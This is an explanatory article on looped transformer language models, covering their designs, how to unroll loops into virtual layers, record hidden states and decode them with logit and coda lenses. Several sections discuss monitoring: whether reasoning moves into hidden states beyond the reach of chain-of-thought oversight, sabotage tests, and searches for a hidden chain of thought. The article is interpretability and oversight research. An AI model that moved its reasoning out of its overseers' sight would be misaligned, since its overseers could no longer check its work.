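# Unrolling Recurrent-Depth Transformers to Study Their Internal Computation

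## Recurrent-depth models and their hidden computation

A recurrent-depth transformer, also called a looped transformer or looped language model, is a language model that runs one group of its layers several times before it predicts the next piece of text. Most language models run every layer once per prediction. Repeating layers lets a model do more computation without storing more weights, and each repetition produces an intermediate result that doesn't appear in the output text.

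### An ordinary transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up each prompt token's embedding, a vector of some thousands of numbers. Each layer then takes in the vectors for all token positions and outputs an updated vector of the same length for each position. The set of vectors passed from one layer to the next is called the hidden state.

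A transformer layer has two parts. Attention draws information into each position from the positions before it. The second part, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vectors that come in. If we leave out the normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors to keep their size in check, a layer computes

a = x + Attention(x)

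x′ = a + MLP(a)

where x is the hidden state on the way in and x′ the hidden state on the way out. The "x +" and the "a +" are residual connections. Each part works out an update, and the layer adds that update to what was already there, so the hidden state is a running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, follow common usage in calling this running sum the residual stream.

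After the last layer, the model normalises the final hidden state and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, which is high when the hidden state points in a similar direction to that token's row. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text, and starts again from the first layer to predict the next one. TinyLlama, an ordinary model with 22 layers, therefore runs 22 layers for each token, whether it is predicting the word "the" or the last digit of a long multiplication.

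### Running the same layers again

Residual connections also make looping feasible. Since all layers add to the same running sum, the vectors leaving a late layer are much like those entering an earlier one. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* that one can therefore take a group of layers from a finished model and feed its output back in as its input. A model trained with this loop learns to use the repetition.

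The repeated group is the core, and one run through it is a pass. Many designs add a prelude, layers that run once before the core and encode the prompt, and a coda, layers that run once afterwards and prepare the final state for the output matrix. In 2025 Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained the model that set this pattern, Huginn-0125, with 3.5 billion parameters and 800 billion tokens of text. Its whole computation fits in four lines:

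e = P(x)

s₀ ~ N(0, σ²)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

Here x stands for the prompt's tokens, P for the prelude, R for the core, C for the coda, r for the number of passes and p for the probabilities of the next token. The second line starts the loop from random noise, which contains nothing about the prompt. The prompt enters through e, the prelude's output, which the core receives again at every pass. This is called input injection. At each token position, Huginn joins the current state and e end to end into a vector of 10,560 numbers, and a learned matrix maps that back to the usual 5,280 before the first core layer runs. Geiping and colleagues took the random start and input injection from earlier work on small recurrent networks, where the combination had pushed the loop towards an end state that does not depend on where it began.

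Geiping and colleagues also varied the number of passes, r, drawing it at random for each training sequence from a distribution with a mean of about 32 and a long tail of higher values. Huginn stores only eight layers, two in the prelude, four in the core and two in the coda. With 32 passes it executes 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, which can be written out, or unrolled, as a single long stack. The training loss depends only on the prediction after the last pass, and to save memory the error signal travels back through at most the last eight passes. Nothing in this procedure directly rewards legible early states, which matters when interpreting them.

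Huginn finishes its loop before it emits each token, so more passes mean more computation on that token, however short the text is. This is easy to confuse with an older kind of recurrence, in which a network carries a state from each word to the next. Despite its title, *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) describes a modern design of the older kind. Its decoder passes its final hidden state from token to token, so the chain of computation grows with the text while the number of layers per token stays the same.

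Looping also differs from written chain of thought, the method behind most current reasoning models, in which a model writes out intermediate steps as text and then conditions on them. *Loop as a Bridge* (2026) describes chain of thought as scaling the length of the sequence and looping as scaling the depth of computation. A model using chain of thought must reduce its hidden state to a single token at every written step, whereas a loop passes on the full vectors. Geiping and colleagues add that a looped model needs no specially prepared examples of reasoning and no very long context. The two methods can also be combined. When Huginn writes out its steps on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it gets between 35 and 42 percent right with 32 passes, depending on how strictly the answers are graded, and none with a single pass.

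### The models that researchers study

*Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorts most looped language models into two families, descended from Huginn and from Ouro, which Zhu and colleagues released in 2025. Ouro has no separate prelude or coda. Its core is the entire stack, which runs four times, and the loop starts from the token embeddings. Ouro also has no input injection, so once the loop has started, the only information available about the prompt is what the hidden state has kept. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) calls this a carry loop and calls Huginn's arrangement a re-read loop.

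Ouro's training loss covers the prediction after every pass, so its output matrix is trained on all four states, whereas Huginn's coda and output matrix are trained only on the last. This difference matters for reading Ouro's states. Ouro also has an exit gate, a small trained component that estimates after each pass whether the model could stop there.

McLeish and colleagues used less compute to build Huginn-like models by converting TinyLlama, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, ordinary models of about a billion parameters. With TinyLlama, they kept the first four layers as the prelude, discarded the next six, made the following eight the core and kept the last four as the coda. Further training then repaired the damage and taught the model to loop. These retrofitted models are useful for research because each can be compared with the ordinary model it came from. Parcae, from Prairie and colleagues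 (2026), is a re-read model trained from scratch in several sizes.

| Model | Parameters | Prelude / core / coda layers | Passes in training | Loop starts from | Input injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 3.5B | 2 / 4 / 2 | random, mean 32 | noise | yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 1.4B | none / 24 / none | 4 | token embeddings | no |
| Ouro 2.6B | 2.6B | none / 48 / none | 4 | token embeddings | no |
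| Retrofitted Llama 3.2 | from a 1B parent | 2 / 4 / 2 | random, mean 32 | noise | yes |
| Retrofitted OLMo 2 | from a 1B parent | 4 / 6 / 4 | random, mean 16 | noise | yes |
| Parcae 1.3B | 1.3B | 8 / 8 / 8 | random, mean 8 | noise | yes |

McLeish and colleagues tried several shapes for their retrofits, so other papers may describe a "retrofitted Llama" with different numbers.

Huginn and Ouro differ in nearly everything, including size, training data, tokenizer and loop design. If their hidden states behave differently, comparing the released models alone cannot show which difference is responsible. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their own versions from scratch on the same data. Each stored 28 layers (730 million parameters) and executed 112, counting repeats. The Ouro-style model ran all 28 layers four times, while the Huginn-style model ran a core of 12 layers eight times between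 a prelude and a coda of eight layers each. Confining the loop to the middle layers raised the score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 20.8 to 32.8 percent. Adding input injection then raised the score on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks with worked examples in the prompt, by 6.6 points but lowered the MATH500 score by 3.6 points. Injection may help when the model must keep going back to material in the prompt. The complete Huginn-style model beat the Ouro-style one on all ten benchmarks, though benchmark scores don't show what happens inside either model.

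### From the Universal Transformer to commercial models

Looping is nearly as old as the transformer. In 2018, the Universal Transformer of Dehghani and colleagues applied shared weights repeatedly across depth, drawing on Graves's 2016 work on networks that learn when to stop computing. Several groups later shared weights between layers with a fixed number of repetitions, mostly for efficiency, while others showed that small recurrent networks could learn algorithms well. Transformers without looping remained the standard, but interest in looping revived in 2025, when Huginn and Ouro showed that it works at billions of parameters and hundreds of billions of training tokens.

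By late 2026 looping had reached commercial models. The largest on public record is GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Z.ai announced on 23 November 2026. Its first 26 layers run once, layers 27 to 54 run twice, and the last 24 run once, so 78 stored layers produce 106 layer runs (Maier, 2026, *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*). Z.ai converted it from an existing model, GLM-5, on the grounds that looped models trained from scratch have tended to perform worse than ordinary ones with the same training budget. At first, the second pass overwrote the hidden state, which made its values grow from pass to pass and gave the later layers inputs unlike those in training. Z.ai then added a gate that controls how much of the update is written back for each token and each pass.

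Outsiders cannot yet examine GLM-5.4's hidden states because its weights are not public. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes a plan to publish them "after completing necessary safety hardening". The American company Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, whose weights are already open, three days before GLM-5.4. Inkling 2 Mini has about 26 billion parameters, and according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), 12 of its 24 layers run three times per token. Reports have also attributed a looped design to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but in September Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treated this as a rumour.

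Research on hidden states has concentrated on Huginn and Ouro, which have at most 3.5 billion parameters and run for either four passes or dozens. The commercial models are far larger and loop two or three times. Findings from the smaller models may carry over to the commercial ones, but researchers still need to check this.

### Why look inside

Much AI oversight relies on reading what a reasoning model writes before it answers, but this misses any work the model completes in its hidden states. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) examines this problem using a research variant that can run for different numbers of passes. The length of task the model could manage without writing any reasoning, measured by the time a person would need, rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. When the model did write its reasoning, the text grew shorter as passes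 increased but stayed legible. Tests for sabotage showed no upward trend.

Z.ai found something similar in a trial at 30 billion parameters. The looped version scored higher than the unlooped one on all five benchmarks and wrote 2 to about 15 percent fewer tokens. Z.ai attributes this to some of the reasoning moving from the text into the extra depth. Maier thinks this is plausible but not established, because the looped version also had about 10 percent more training compute.

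Ordinary models also compute in hidden states, and deeper ones do more of their work there. Raschka observes that a larger model would, like a looped one, need fewer written steps. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once, and perhaps slightly easier, since shared weights limit what the layers can do. This comparison seems right but incomplete. Developers fix an ordinary model's depth when they build it, whereas the same essay says a developer under competitive pressure could turn up the number of loops with trivial effort. As one indication of how far loops can usefully be increased, the research variant of Inkling 2 Mini kept improving on a serial reasoning benchmark up to ten passes, twice as many as it had in training.

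## How the unrolled stack is built

Unrolling turns a loop into a row of copies. Take the function f(x) = 0.5x + 1, start from 0 and apply it three times. The results are 1, 1.5 and 1.75. We can draw the same calculation as a network of three layers:

x₁ = f₁(x₀)

x₂ = f₂(x₁)

x₃ = f₃(x₂)

Here f₁, f₂ and f₃ all multiply by 0.5 and add 1, so the arithmetic is the same as before. A program running the loop keeps one variable and overwrites it at every step, so 1.5 is lost when 1.75 is computed. In the unrolled version, 1.5 is the output of layer two, so we can store it, compare it with other outputs, or replace it with another number and see how x₃ changes.

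Unrolling is much older than the transformer. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, adapt a 1986 diagram by Rumelhart and colleagues of a three-neuron recurrent network unrolled into a feedforward network, with a new copy of the neurons for each step. The copies must share their weights. To keep them equal during training, the training program adds together every copy's correction to a weight and makes one update.

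Ouro is the simplest looped language model to unroll. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, write it as a composition of functions, which for four passes is

F⁽⁴⁾ = Out ∘ M ∘ M ∘ M ∘ M ∘ Emb

The function on the right runs first. Emb looks up the token embeddings, M is the whole stack of layers, and Out converts the final state into token scores. With a single M, this is an ordinary transformer. In the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model, M contains 48 different layers, and the unrolled stack runs through them four times. Each execution of a layer is a virtual layer, so the model has 4 × 48 = 192 virtual layers. The unrolled version must also keep a normalisation step between passes, which the formula leaves out.

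### Huginn, case by case

Huginn is harder to unroll because it has a prelude, a coda and input injection. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang et al., 2025) gives a formula for every state in the unrolled model. In the version below, hᵢ is the hidden state after i layer executions, r is the number of passes, and P, R and C are layers of the prelude, core and coda.

| Which states | Formula | What runs |
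|---|---|---|
| i = 0 | h₀ = Emb(x) | the embedding lookup |
| i = 1, 2 | hᵢ = Pᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) | the two prelude layers |
| i = 3 | h₃ = R₁(h₂, n) | the first core layer, first pass |
| i = 4 to 2 + 4r, where i − 3 is not a multiple of 4 | hᵢ = Rⱼ(hᵢ₋₁) | core layer 2, 3 or 4 |
| i = 4 to 2 + 4r, where i − 3 is a multiple of 4 | hᵢ = R₁(h₂, hᵢ₋₁) | the first core layer, later passes |
| the last two | hᵢ = Cₘ(hᵢ₋₁) | the two coda layers |

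The state h₂ is the prelude's output, the encoded prompt called e in the four-line summary of Huginn. The first core layer takes two inputs: h₂ and either the random noise n, on the first pass, or the fourth core layer's output from the previous pass, on every later one. The other core layers take one input each, as in an ordinary transformer. A core layer's number within the core is j = ((i − 3) mod 4) + 1. For the coda, m = i − (2 + 4r), which is 1 for the first layer and 2 for the second.

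When i = 33 in a run with 16 passes, subtracting 3 leaves 30, which is seven groups of four with a remainder of 2. Seven passes have therefore finished, and h₃₃ is the output of the third core layer on the eighth pass.

The unrolled stack has 2 + 4r + 2 layer executions. Lu and colleagues used r = 16 for most of their experiments, which gives 2 + 64 + 2 = 68 executions. With the embeddings, there are 69 states to examine.

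The formula treats R₁ as one step, although R₁ includes the learned matrix that merges the two inputs. The formula also has no separate line for the normalisation that Geiping and colleagues place at the end of the core. Anyone recording the fourth core layer should state whether they recorded it before or after that normalisation, since the two differ in scale.

### A chain with extra edges

In an ordinary transformer, the hidden state at one depth, taken over all token positions, determines everything computed above it. The same is true of unrolled Ouro, but not of Huginn, because h₂ feeds Huginn's first core layer on every pass. The unrolled Huginn is a chain with extra edges from h₂ to each pass after the first. At r = 16 there are 15 extra edges, not counting the ordinary link from h₂ to h₃.

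Geiping and colleagues explain the design by comparing it to gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps. Each step uses both the current guess and the data. If the data were used only to make the first guess, later guesses could not be checked against it.

These edges affect how we should interpret experiments. Suppose a researcher replaces the state at the end of pass 8 with one from a different prompt. In Huginn, pass 9 still receives the original prompt's h₂ along with the new state, so a complete replacement has to change both. Replacing the state would be enough in an ordinary transformer, because the layers above would then compute from the new prompt alone.

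Huginn's output depends on the prompt, the number of passes and the random start, n, so two runs on the same prompt can have different hidden states throughout. Geiping and colleagues started the loop from several values of n and found similar trajectories each time, including the same orbits and drifts. The start therefore seems to matter little to the overall pattern, but the exact hidden states can still differ, so a comparison between two prompts should use the same n for both.

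### Numbering the virtual layers

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, number the virtual layers with one formula for each model:

Ouro 2.6B: v = 48 × step + layer

Huginn: v = 2 + 4k + i

All indices start at zero. In Ouro, "step" is the pass and "layer" is the position within the stack, so layer 26 on the third pass is at 48 × 2 + 26 = 122. In Huginn, k is the pass, i is the core layer, and the constant 2 accounts for the prelude. The third core layer on the eighth pass has k = 7 and i = 2, so it is at 2 + 28 + 2 = 32.

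Lu and colleagues' formula gives that same Huginn state the number 33, because their state 0 is the embeddings. In Wang and Reid's numbering, 33 is the fourth core layer, where the pass ends. An off-by-one error therefore assigns a result to the wrong layer and, at the end of a pass, to the wrong pass. This can be serious in Huginn because Lu and colleagues found that the fourth core layer's states decode very differently from those of its neighbours.

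In a model with p prelude layers and c core layers, layer i of the core on pass k has the number v = p + c × k + i in the unrolled stack. In Ouro, p is zero. Dividing v − p by c gives the pass as the whole part and the layer as the remainder. Changing the number of passes doesn't renumber the core layers, but it moves the coda, which is at 66 and 67 in Huginn with 16 passes and at 130 and 131 with 32.

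The core's virtual layers fit naturally into a grid. For Huginn with 16 passes, it looks like this:

| | Core layer 1 | Core layer 2 | Core layer 3 | Core layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Pass 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Pass 3 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| Pass 16 | 62 | 63 | 64 | 65 |

Blayney and colleagues plot their measurements along both directions of such a grid. To group by pass, they draw one line for each row, with depth as a percentage so that the lines overlap. This shows how the computation changes over a pass and whether later passes repeat the pattern. To group by layer, they draw one line for each column, which shows whether a stored layer behaves the same way each time it runs. In a retrofitted Llama, they found that the spread of attention rises and falls repeatedly along the full stack but forms several nearly flat lines when grouped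 by layer.

### One state per pass or one per layer

A researcher can also record only the last column of the grid. *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) does this to measure how abruptly information becomes readable as a model runs. At each recorded state, a linear probe (a simple classifier) predicts a property such as whether a sentence is grammatical. The index is the steepness of an S-shaped curve fitted to the probe's accuracy across the states. For Huginn with 32 passes, this method records 2 + 32 + 2 = 36 points instead of the full stack's 132.

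One state per pass is enough for some questions. Geiping and colleagues measured how quickly individual tokens settled by comparing the state at the end of each pass with the state after 128 passes. They did not need the states between layers inside the core.

But recording the hidden state only once per pass misses any changes within the pass. In several looped models, Blayney and colleagues found that each core layer approaches its own fixed point, a state that a further pass leaves unchanged. The hidden state then repeats the same cycle on every pass, but a recording of the last layer alone would show no change.

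The choice also affects any measurement that depends on the spacing between points. If probe accuracy jumps during a single pass, the rise can spread over four points in a full recording, but it falls between two neighbouring points in a per-pass recording and looks much steeper. Rahbar reports a steepness of 111.0 for Huginn along its depth and 234.8 along its passes, and attributes the difference to the recurrent architecture. A change in spacing alone can produce such a gap, so the two figures are weak evidence for that explanation. Huginn is also the only model missing from Rahbar's control test, which repeated the measurement with shuffled labels.

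### More than one way to unroll

So far, the diagram's only direction has been depth. Mozer and colleagues point out that a transformer has three ordered dimensions: its layers, the positions of the input tokens, and the successive runs in which it generates text. Unlike a simple recurrent network, which unrolls in only one way, a transformer with recurrent connections can unroll in several, depending on which of these dimensions the recurrence follows.

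When Huginn or Ouro reads a prompt, each virtual layer processes all positions in parallel before the next one begins. The unrolled model is then a grid of virtual layers by token positions, with repetition only along the depth axis. Mozer and colleagues contrast this with designs that process a block of tokens, then send information from the deep layers back to the shallow ones before the next block. In another design, this feedback happens after every token, so the states at earlier positions keep changing as the text grows. Even with the same stored layers, these designs unroll into different sets of states with different connections between them.

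The direction of the loop also limits what a model can keep track of. Suppose a text describes a long series of changes to one object, each depending on the result of the one before. In a depth-unrolled model, a layer can draw on earlier positions only through states from lower layers. Each new result therefore has to form at a higher layer than the last, until no layers remain. Looping adds layers, but a fixed number of passes still limits the depth. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have shortcuts. For example, a model can find whether a sequence of n digits contains an odd number of ones by combining the digits in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which takes about log₂ n layers.

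Text generation complicates the diagram further. Attention summarises each token position in vectors called keys and values, which software normally stores in a cache so that later tokens can use them. With one cache entry for each virtual layer, virtual layer 20 at a new position reads what virtual layer 20 computed at earlier positions, as it would without a cache. Geiping and colleagues describe three ways to make Huginn cheaper to run, all of which alter these connections:

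- **Stopping early.** The model stops looping on a token once another pass barely changes its prediction. Later tokens then use the deepest keys and values available for that token, so a token on pass 20 may read from one that stopped at pass 9.
- **Sharing the cache.** With room for 16 passes, the 17th pass overwrites the entries from the first. A new token's first pass can then read what earlier tokens computed on their 17th.
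- **Starting warm.** The loop for a new token starts from the previous token's final state instead of noise. This links the top of one token's loop to the bottom of the next, as in the older, token-to-token kind of recurrence.

The first two changes had little effect on the quality of Huginn's replies. On MTBench, a test of conversation, the model scored 5.63 normally, 5.56 with early stopping and 5.86 with a shared cache that held only four passes. But the hidden states can still differ, and an unrolled diagram that ignores these settings would have the wrong connections. Wang and Reid avoid this problem by running all their computations without a cache.

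### Recording the states

Most software for studying transformers is written for models that run each layer once. The usual tool is a hook, a function that runs whenever a layer finishes and copies the layer's output. If the hook saves each copy under the layer's name, each pass of a looped model overwrites the copy from the previous one. A 16-pass run of Huginn then produces no error but leaves the researcher with eight states instead of 68, and the four from the core all come from the last pass.

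Wang and Reid solve this with what they call a virtual-unrolling adapter. It replaces the model's list of layers with a longer list of stand-ins, one for each virtual layer. Each stand-in refers to a stored layer and one execution of it, and its hook runs only for that execution. Existing analysis code can then run unmodified, treating Huginn as a 68-layer model or Ouro as a 192-layer model.

The procedure for one recording is as follows:

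1. Choose the number of passes and fix the random start.
2. Set the execution counter for every stored layer to zero.
3. Run the model. Each time a layer finishes, calculate its virtual-layer number from the counter and save a copy of the state under that number.
4. Check the recording before analysing it.

The check matters because several other mistakes also produce plausible data. Two of them arise when researchers calculate a Jacobian, the table of how much each number in a later state would change if a number in an earlier state changed slightly. This requires the software to track gradients. Huginn's code divides its passes into a group without gradient tracking and a group with it. If the user gives the number of passes as a single number, the code puts all of them in the group without tracking, and every Jacobian through the loop is exactly zero. A researcher could mistake this for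 evidence that early passes have no influence on later ones. Wang and Reid avoid this error by requesting zero passes without tracking and r with it.

The other problem comes from gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding intermediate states during the forward pass and recomputing them when it needs gradients. Recomputing them runs the layers again, which triggers the hooks and advances the counters, so states can end up under the wrong virtual-layer numbers.

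Huginn's random start can also spoil a recording, because the model draws new noise on each run. If a researcher alters one state and compares the result with an unaltered run, the difference includes the effect of the new noise. Averages are affected too, because they mix computations that started from different states. To avoid this, Wang and Reid reset the random-number generator before every run and turn off any noise the model adds during testing.

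| Failure | Result | Prevention or check |
|---|---|---|
| Hook overwrites earlier passes | only the last pass survives | confirm that each stored layer gives a different state on each execution |
| Passes run without gradient tracking | Jacobians are exactly zero | confirm that the Jacobian is non-zero at every pass |
| Model draws a new random start | runs are not comparable | run the same prompt twice and require identical results, bit for bit |
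| Gradient checkpointing repeats layers | states have the wrong numbers | turn checkpointing off and count the executions |

Wang and Reid also check that the last recorded state reproduces the model's own token scores exactly. This catches a missing step near the output, but it can't replace the other checks, because a faulty hook that keeps only the last pass would still save the correct final state. The check that states differ between passes is clearer on early passes, since successive states differ very little once a model has nearly reached a fixed point.

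Published descriptions should state exactly where the hook was attached. Rahbar reports that the standard option for returning hidden states does not expose Huginn's individual passes, so a custom hook is needed. In one appendix of that paper, the hook is on a layer in the model's general layer list, while in another it is on the final layer of the core. If these are different layers, the hook would capture different states.

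### What is exact and what grows

If the number of passes and the starting state are fixed, the unrolled model performs the same operations in the same order as the recurrent model, so its output is identical. Its derivatives are also exact, since they pass through the same normalisation steps and shared weights.

The copies in Huginn are identical because the core has no input that identifies the current pass. Geiping and colleagues tried adding one and found that models with this input could not extrapolate to different numbers of passes. Because the copies are identical, a 32-pass run contains every core state of a 16-pass run with the same prompt and starting state. To get the 16-pass output, only the coda has to run again, on the state after pass 16.

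If the number of passes depends on the token, no single stack describes every token. Zhu and colleagues end Ouro's loop when the exit gate's cumulative probability of stopping crosses a chosen threshold. Suppose the probabilities of stopping at the first three passes, each given that the loop hasn't already stopped, are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. The cumulative values are then 0.1, 0.46 and 0.784, so a threshold of 0.5 would stop the model after three passes, while another token might stop after one. Researchers can still unroll each computation after it has finished, but some tokens may have no state at a given depth. Setting the number of passes in advance avoids this.

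Each extra pass adds states to record. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that the memory used by a standard cache grows too, in proportion to the number of passes, because the cache stores keys and values for every layer on every pass. One Huginn state has 5,280 numbers per token, which take about 10.6 kilobytes at two bytes each. For a 128-token prompt, a full recording takes about 92 megabytes with 16 passes, 178 with 32 and 697 with 128. Recording only the prelude layers, the coda layers and the end of each pass reduces the 16-pass figure to 27 megabytes.

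The number of comparisons grows faster than storage because possible pairs increase roughly with the square of the number of states. With 16 passes, Huginn has 68 virtual layers, which form 2,278 pairs. With 128 passes, it has 516 virtual layers and 132,870 pairs.

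## Reading each state as a prediction

Each state in the unrolled stack is a list of unlabeled numbers. One way to interpret a state is to treat it as the last one and compute the model's prediction from it, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens are then ranked by score, and rank 1 is the model's top prediction.

### The logit lens and the coda lens

The logit lens passes a hidden state h straight to the model's final normalisation and its output matrix, U:

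z = U · Norm(h)

Here z is the list of token scores. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 to study ordinary GPT models. In such a model, the final state equals h plus everything the remaining layers add. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* that the logit lens treats these additions as zero. It therefore measures how close a state already is to one the output matrix can use. If the right token scores poorly, the state may lack the information, or a later layer may still have to convert it into a form the matrix can use.

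The tuned lens, a trained alternative to the logit lens, fits a simple map for each layer that predicts the final output from that layer's state. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens because they wanted to know what the state contains now, rather than what it would become after more processing.

Huginn fits the logit lens's assumption less well than most models. According to Geiping and colleagues, its layers normalise the running sum itself, once after attention and once after the MLP. Even a layer that added nothing would still rescale the vector. In addition, the logit lens skips Huginn's two coda layers. Lu and colleagues therefore also use a coda lens, which runs the coda, C, first:

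z = U · Norm(C(Norm(h)))

The coda lens assumes that h resembles the states the coda received in training, which is true at the end of a pass. The first nine passes of a 16-pass run produce the same core states as a nine-pass run from the same noise, so the coda lens after pass 9 gives exactly what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

There is no such guarantee in the middle of a pass. Huginn never sends the output of its second core layer to the coda, in training or in use, so a strange readout there may be due more to the lens than to the state.

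Even at the end of a pass, the coda lens matches the model's output only if the state is normalised the right number of times. Huginn's normalisation divides a vector by the typical size of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. With weights of 1 and 2, the vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 2). Normalising again gives about (0.63, 2.53), so the second coordinate is four times the first instead of twice. Huginn's core already ends with a normalisation, so applying the coda lens formula to a state recorded after that step normalises it twice and doesn't quite reproduce the model's output.

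Readouts from early passes also need careful interpretation. The formula that Geiping and colleagues used to draw pass counts implies that only a few percent of training sequences stopped at pass 8 or earlier. The coda lens correctly shows what Huginn would predict after two passes, but Huginn almost never had to predict that early during training.

Ouro has no coda, so applying the logit lens at the end of a pass uses the model's whole output path. Olszowiec and colleagues note that this needs no approximation, because every pass ends at the same place in the network as the final pass.

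### Digits through one lens, noise through the other

Lu and colleagues applied both lenses to all 68 virtual layers of Huginn at 16 passes. Their questions combined two operations on one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2. A system message told the model to give only the final answer, and four solved examples showed the format. The team chose such simple arithmetic because Huginn answered only 19 percent of the full set of 2,000 questions correctly.

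For the first 100 questions, they took the token that Huginn finally predicted and averaged its rank at every virtual layer. With the logit lens, the token ranked well at most core layers but dropped sharply at the fourth, on pass after pass. With the coda lens, the pattern reversed: the token ranked well at the fourth layer and poorly at the others. These are the top five tokens for one question on pass 16:

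| Core layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| 2 | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| 3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| 4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Both columns describe the same four states. At layer 4, nearly all of the coda lens's top five tokens across the 100 questions were digits or minus signs, compared with almost none of the logit lens's.

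The digits take several passes to appear. After pass 1, the coda lens gave the same five tokens (a hyphen, "Question", "Your", "Answer" and "The") at layer 4 for all three questions that Lu and colleagues print. By pass 8, the top tokens were digits, and they differed between questions.

Huginn's state after layer 4 looks like noise through the logit lens, but the coda recovers digits from it. The information is therefore still there in another form, and Huginn does not lose the answer at layer 4 and find it again at the next layer. Lu and colleagues suggest that layer 4 differs because its output feeds both the next pass and the coda. Blayney and colleagues' finding that each core layer approaches its own fixed point offers a related explanation. Under either explanation, a researcher has to check each lens separately for each layer.

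Lu and colleagues contrast these swings with ordinary models, where early layers form a rough guess and later ones refine it smoothly, though the refinement in ordinary models isn't always smooth. Curth and colleagues gave short stories about families to models with up to 14 billion parameters and asked how two people were related. The logit lens showed family words becoming likely about two-thirds of the way through the layers, but in almost all the models their probability dipped again in the final layers. Huginn's swings are much larger, and they recur on every pass.

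### Looking for a hidden chain of thought

Huginn might use its passes to work through a problem step by step without outputting the steps. Lu and colleagues tested this with questions that have an intermediate result. For 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the final answer is 7. If Huginn multiplies on an early pass and adds on a later one, 6 should rise in the ranking before 7 does.

They kept 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. They then followed both digits across the passes, with the word "the" as a comparison. They used the logit lens at core layer 3 and the coda lens at core layer 4 because these combinations of lens and layer agreed best with the final prediction.

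Both digits rose quickly in rank during the early passes, with the final answer above the intermediate result. None of the core layers showed a delay between the two digits. In most examples, however, the digits swapped order at around pass 6. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may be re-evaluating its answer in light of the intermediate result, but they did not investigate further. The swap also seems to conflict with their statement that the final answer consistently ranked higher.

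The test has some weaknesses. Every digit should rise once the model predicts that the answer is a number, so an unrelated digit would have been a better comparison than "the". Huginn could also do both operations within one pass, and one reading per pass would then miss their order. Finally, this kind of lens shows what the model is ready to write next, so it could miss a 6 that the model needs only for an addition and stores in a form that doesn't resemble the token "6".

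Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out a hidden chain of thought that is too subtle or too spread out for these tools to detect. As a next step, they recommend activation patching, which involves replacing a state and observing the effect.

Their last experiment does not use a lens. They gave Huginn the GSM8K word problems with eight solved examples and told it to answer without writing out steps. It got 3.11 percent right with 4 passes, 4.47 with 8, 4.78 with 16 and 4.93 with 32, a rise from 41 to 65 correct answers out of 1,319. More passes brought no further gain, and the score was 4.62 percent at 256. When Huginn wrote out its steps, with 64 passes, it scored 24.87 percent under strict grading and 38.13 under lenient grading.

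Looping is therefore a poor substitute for written reasoning in this model. The scores don't rule out hidden reasoning steps in the loop, since a chain of two or three could exist and still be too short for most word problems.

Von Busch (2026) takes a more hopeful view of Huginn. BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* describes a 30-hour research sprint in which von Busch arrived at the coda lens independently. Von Busch also found the plain logit lens unreadable and the coda version informative. When Huginn calculated 732 + 359 = 1091, the leading candidate for the third digit was 0 until pass 22 and became the correct 9 at pass 23 of 32. A 16-pass run would therefore have given the wrong answer.

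Von Busch calls these individual examples preliminary, and they are compatible with what Lu and colleagues found. A change from a wrong digit to the right one shows that late passes can correct an answer, but a hidden chain of thought would require a useful intermediate result to appear before the answer.

### A conflict over the last core layer

Wang and Reid also applied the logit lens to Huginn at 16 passes, and their result looks like the opposite of Lu and colleagues'. They measured the probability that each state gave to the token that actually came next. From the fourth pass onwards, this probability averaged between 0.02 and 0.045, and within each pass it peaked at the last core layer, which Lu and colleagues found unreadable. Even the peak is low compared with the 0.61 to 0.65 measured at the end of each Ouro pass, where training made the states readable.

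| | Lu and colleagues | Wang and Reid |
|---|---|---|
| Readout | normalisation, then output matrix | "unembed(h)" |
| Number of the last core layer on pass 16 | 66 | 65 |
| Prompts | 100 arithmetic questions | 8 chat prompts and the model's replies |
| Positions | the last one, just before the answer | all |
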